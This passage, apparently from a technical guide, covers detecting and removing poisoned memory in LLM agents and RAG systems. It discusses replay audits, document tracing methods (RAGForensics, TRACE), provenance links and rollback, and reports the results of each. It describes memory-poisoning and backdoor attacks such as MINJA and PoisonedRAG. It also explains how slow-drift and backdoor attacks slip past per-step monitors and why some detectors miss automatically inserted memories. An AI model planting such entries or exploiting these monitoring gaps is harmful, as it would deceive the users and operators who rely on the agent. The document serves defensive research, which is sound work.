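| Count | Runs many sample requests and notes which entries come up unusually often or rarely | One published test of "often", with poor results |
| Replay | Repeats past requests with suspect entries removed | Published tests |
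| Compare | Checks whether the agent's actions change | Published tests |

Freezing the store during the audit matters because every write or deletion can change what the retriever returns, so two replays might differ for reasons unrelated to the suspect entry. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a method for auditing agent memory after an attack, scores every entry against one unchanged copy and deletes nothing until the end. The replays also need simulated tools, because real ones may repeat past actions, such as paying an old invoice.

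In an old store, most entries may lack a known source. The auditor therefore can't use the list to decide what to delete, but can use it to decide the order in which to test entries.

Retrieval counts are also a weak way to find poisoned entries. When Tan and colleagues deleted the most frequently retrieved memories, attack success fell by 3 to 14 points in four of six settings and rose slightly in the other two. Looking for low counts doesn't isolate AgentPoison's entries either, because legitimate instructions for rare events can also have low counts.

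### Replaying requests without a suspect entry

Tan and colleagues start from a request q that led to a harmful output y. They remove one retrieved memory m, run the request again to get a new output y′, and calculate

influence(m) = h(q, y) − h(q, y′)

where h is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one. An entry has an influence of 1 if the harm disappears without it.

This score fails when several planted entries support the same action. If two entries can each mislead the agent alone, removing either leaves the other in place, so both get an influence score of 0. Tan and colleagues therefore add a second score, which is high for a memory that contradicts others on similar subjects. The final ranking weights influence at 0.6 and contradiction at 0.4.

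They tested the method against MINJA, the attack that an ordinary user can carry out just by asking questions. One agent answered multiple-choice questions, and 20% of the records in its memory were planted. The other shopped on a simulated website, and 15% of its records were planted. The table shows attack success after each kind of clean-up.

| Agent and model | No clean-up | Most-retrieved deleted | Replay alone | Contradictions alone | Both scores |
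|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 67.0% | 32.0% | 46.0% | 0% |
| Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 50.0% | 52.0% | 34.0% | 32.0% | 0% |
| Questions, DeepSeek | 70.0% | 73.0% | 28.0% | 49.0% | 10.0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83.3% | 69.2% | 48.3% | 47.2% | 0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o-mini | 80.0% | 77.2% | 46.1% | 45.0% | 0% |
| Shopping, DeepSeek | 80.0% | 66.2% | 45.6% | 50.0% | 0% |

The combination clearly works better than either score alone, but the attack success rates of zero depend heavily on the chosen weight. With a weight of 0.4 or 0.8 on influence, attack success after the audit was between 19% and 40%. A company auditing its own store has no labelled attacks to tune the weight on. Tan and colleagues also retested the cleaned memory on the same tasks that had revealed the harm, so the results don't show whether the audit would remove entries with a different trigger. They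 don't report how many honest records the audit deleted.

The method also stops working when too much of the memory is planted. With 24% of the shopping agent's memory planted, attack success after the audit was 80% to 87%, no better than before the audit. Attack success against the question-answering agent jumped similarly at 25%. Tan and colleagues explain that this many planted records support one another and no longer look unusual, and they suggest rolling back the whole memory instead.

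*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares actions in more detail. It restores the agent to its state just before an action and runs it twice from there, with the same tools and random seed. For one run, a language model rewrites a single memory to remove any suspected harmful instruction while keeping the useful facts. The method then checks whether the agent chose a different tool, different details or a different order of steps. It also records whether the attack or rule violation disappeared and whether the task now succeeded.

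In the paper's example, an agent is booking a flight. One memory looks suspicious because of its high perplexity and relevance, but it is harmless. A routine-looking memory supplies the attacker's payment address, and the leak stops only when that memory changes, so an auditor who deleted the most suspicious-looking entry would have left the poisoned one in place.

Replays take a lot of compute, since each one reruns the rest of the task. They also need repeating, because a model can behave differently from one run to the next. If an agent misbehaves in 60% of runs and the auditor removes a harmless entry, a single replay will still look clean 40% of the time, but five in a row will look clean only about 1% of the time. Testing five memories for each of 20 odd actions, with five repeats, takes 500 replays. Pan and colleagues run the replays offline and use the results to train a smaller model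 that scores memories during live use.

An auditor can also remove all the suspect entries, confirm that the bad action stops, and then restore half of them. This helps when any one of several planted entries can cause the action on its own. If the action returns, the restored half contains a harmful entry, and the auditor splits that half again. Isolating one entry among 1,000 takes about ten rounds. If neither half alone brings the action back, it probably depends on entries from both halves. This procedure is an engineering suggestion and has not been tested.

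All of these replays need a request that sets off the attack. If no past request contained the trigger, every replay will look normal, so a clean audit is weak evidence that the store has no dormant poisoned entries.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its documents

An auditor who has a specific wrong answer can search more narrowly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a tracing system called RAGForensics, which starts when a user reports a wrong answer:

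1. The system retrieves the top K documents for the user's question.
2. A language model reads each document and judges whether it pushes towards the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true.
3. The system sets aside the documents that do, and searches again without them.
4. It stops once it has K documents that pass.

Repeating the search matters because removing five planted documents may bring five more into the results. The method worked about equally well with 5 and with 40 planted documents per question.

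Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 50 wrong answers for each of three attacks on three question sets, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. It missed at most 3.2% of the planted documents and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the honest ones. Error rates stayed below 5% when the attacker adapted by adding a claim that the planted document supports the correct answer, or by inserting the correct answer into the document.

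The judge decides whether a document supports an answer, not whether somebody planted it, so the system would also flag a legitimate but outdated travel policy that led to a wrong answer. More seriously, an attacker could report a correct answer as wrong, and the system would flag the accurate documents that support it. Someone should therefore confirm that the answer is wrong before the system removes anything.

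Wrong answers can also come from the model itself. Zhang and colleagues run the question again after removing the flagged documents, and if the same wrong answer comes back, they conclude that no attack caused it. Their method can't trace attacks meant to cause random errors rather than one chosen answer. RAGCharacter, a later system described in *Needle-in-RAG* (2026), is designed to identify both the document and the exact text responsible.

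### Token influence attribution

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, take a different approach with a system called TRACE. It needs the question, the retrieved documents and access to the language model's internals, but no reported answer, so it can run before the model replies. It measures the influence of each token in a document as

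influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ log P(y | x₁, …, xₙ)‖

where the gradient ∇ is taken with respect to xᵢ, the token's embedding, and y is a fixed opening such as "Yes, the answer is:". The value is large if a small change to the token would greatly change how likely the model is to produce that opening.

TRACE first finds the five most influential tokens in each document, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question. It joins neighbouring tokens into phrases and keeps any phrase that appears in enough documents. It then repeats the calculation with each kept phrase in place of y, and raises an alarm if the same influential tokens again appear across documents.

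Suppose four of five retrieved documents give a false hotel limit of £900. The figure is likely to be influential in all four, so TRACE flags the set and identifies "900" as the suspected target. But five legitimate documents that agree on £150 can produce the same pattern.

Chen and colleagues tested TRACE on PoisonedRAG with six models. At its most sensitive setting, TRACE detected over 90% of attacks in nearly all tests. At its strictest setting, it raised false alarms on fewer than 10% of clean questions. At a balanced setting, averaged over three of the models, it detected 88.1% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13.2% of clean questions. On 17 questions for which at least three unpoisoned documents supported the right answer, the false alarm rate was 39.2%.

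If 1% of questions had poisoned results, only about 6% of the balanced setting's alarms would be correct. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend using TRACE as a first screen, then running further checks on whatever it flags.

| | RAGForensics | TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from | A question and its reported wrong answer | A question and its retrieved documents |
| Model access | Ordinary queries | Gradients, so the builder must run the model |
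| Result | A list of suspect documents | An alarm for the whole set, with a suspected answer |
| One planted document | Can flag it | Likely to miss it |
| Time per question, Llama 3.1 8B | About 9 seconds | About 1.2 seconds |

In Chen and colleagues' own comparison, TRACE detected 95% to 100% of attacks and RAGForensics detected 85% to 99%. However, they used TRACE's most sensitive setting, left out false alarms, and ran RAGForensics on small models instead of GPT-4o-mini. The comparison supports the claim that TRACE is faster, but not that it is more accurate overall. TRACE could supply a suspected answer, which RAGForensics could then use to find the individual documents. An agent with a single planted memory would still need replay or RAGForensics.

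### Finding everything that came from one page

Deleting the document that tracing finds may not end the attack, because the agent may have copied its content elsewhere. *MemoryDojo* expresses the memory after session t as

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

where τₜ is the record of the session and U is whatever the memory system does to save it. The agent reads from the old memory during the session, so a poisoned entry can influence what the agent saves at the end. Removing the original leaves those later entries in place.

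For example, a travel assistant reads a web page that names a fake hotel-booking site. Over the next two weeks, the store accumulates these entries.

| Entry | Content | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Page A | A web page naming the false booking site | None |
| Policy B | The company's limit of £150 a night | None |
| Note C | "Staff book hotels through this site" | Page A |
| Summary D | The booking site and the £150 limit | Note C, Policy B |
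| Procedure E | Steps for booking a hotel | Summary D |
| Note F | The user prefers an aisle seat | The user's message |

Tracing will probably find Procedure E first, because the agent was following it when it made the bad booking. If the builder deletes only that entry, the agent can recreate it from Summary D.

The auditor should instead follow the parent links upwards from E to D, then to C and B, and finally to A. A reviewer finds that Page A is false and Policy B is genuine. The auditor then searches downwards from A, adding every entry with a parent already in the set:

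1. The set starts with Page A.
2. Note C has Page A as a parent, so it joins.
3. Summary D has Note C as a parent, so it joins.
4. Procedure E has Summary D as a parent, so it joins.
5. No other entry has a parent in the set, and the search ends.

The search finds the note, the summary and the procedure, but not Note F. A search for the booking site's name could miss Procedure E, whose text might be only "open the saved booking link".

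The builder can delete Note C, rebuild Summary D from Policy B to keep the hotel limit, and quarantine Procedure E until someone has tested a new version. The system should also block Page A, or the assistant may read it again the next day.

The links work only if the storage program recorded them when the agent wrote each entry. They also tend to include too much, because an entry counts as a parent even if the agent retrieved it but didn't use it. Many entries in the traced set may therefore be harmless.

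If a helper agent copied Procedure E into its own memory under a new name, the links in the first store don't lead to that copy. Entries need identifiers that stay the same across stores. Without them, a builder has to search each agent's memory separately. Search indexes, caches and backups may also hold copies.

If an old store has no parent links, an auditor can use the retrieval log to trace descendants less precisely. Any entry saved in a session that retrieved a bad entry is a possible descendant, and so is anything saved in later sessions that retrieved that descendant. Without a retrieval log, everything the agent saved after the bad page arrived is suspect.

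### Rolling back

Rollback replaces the store with a snapshot from before the attack. Because it doesn't require judging individual entries, it is suitable when too much of the store is poisoned for an audit to work or when nobody recorded the links.

Rollback also discards legitimate entries. If the travel assistant saves 50 entries a day and the builder discovers the attack three weeks after the page arrived, rollback discards 1,050 entries to remove four. The builder can recover many of the legitimate ones by keeping the poisoned store offline and running the entries saved after the rollback point through the current checks in their original order. The builder can start with entries that came directly from the user or an approved source. Summaries and procedures should be left out until the builder can rebuild them from clean material.

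Restoring an old snapshot can bring back outdated or deleted data, such as a supplier's former bank account or personal details that a user has since asked the company to delete. The builder has to apply those corrections and deletions again before the agent uses the store. Rollback doesn't reverse payments, bookings or emails, so someone must also check what the agent did while the bad entries were present.

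The snapshots must also go back to before the poisoned entry was planted. If a company keeps them for 30 days and the entry stays dormant for 60, every remaining snapshot will contain it. Keeping a few monthly copies for a year would cover longer delays at little cost.

### Monitoring whole trajectories

Audits start late if nobody notices the attack. In an article from The Conversation, republished by the technology site Stuff, a University of Regina researcher describes examining 2,614 simulated attack trajectories with Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary. Each trajectory covered a series of steps by an agent with memory, and the attacks were of four types: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift.

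Backdoor and slow-drift attacks could evade tests that judge each step separately. In a backdoor attack, the steps before the trigger contain no misconduct. In slow drift, each change can be too small to attract attention. Suppose planted notes raise an agent's £150 hotel limit by 5% in each of 20 sessions. A check that flags any single rise above 10% would miss every increase, although the limit ends at about £398. A check that applies the same 10% threshold to the total rise from the original limit would flag it in the second session.

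In some of the study's attacks, the agent's behavior seemed to get worse at one stage and recover at the next before the attack succeeded. A tester who stopped at the apparent recovery would have recorded the attack as failed.

*ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports on a study of simulated attacks published in the journal IEEE Access. The article notes that the simulations do not show how common such attacks are in practice. It gives no detection rates, so it is good support for testing agents over many sessions but not for any particular monitor.

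*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* evaluates a monitor of this kind, the detector that looks for a memory search followed by an outgoing message. Jun Wen Leong recommended it as a first filter in an earlier version of the paper but has withdrawn that advice. If 1% of sessions contained an attack, at most 3.85% of the detector's alarms would be real. Checking the recipient's address as well helped less than expected. A rule based on the recipient alone flagged all 129 legitimate emails to outside businesses, and combining it with the detector still flagged 45% of them.

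The detector also depends on what the agent's log contains. It flagged all 39 successful attacks in one test where the agent searched memory through a tool, but none of 57 when the surrounding software inserted memories automatically, because the log then contained no search. Leong notes that standard monitoring tools can record these automatic retrievals too. Builders should turn that recording on even if they don't use a detector, because replay and tracing also depend on knowing which entries the agent read.
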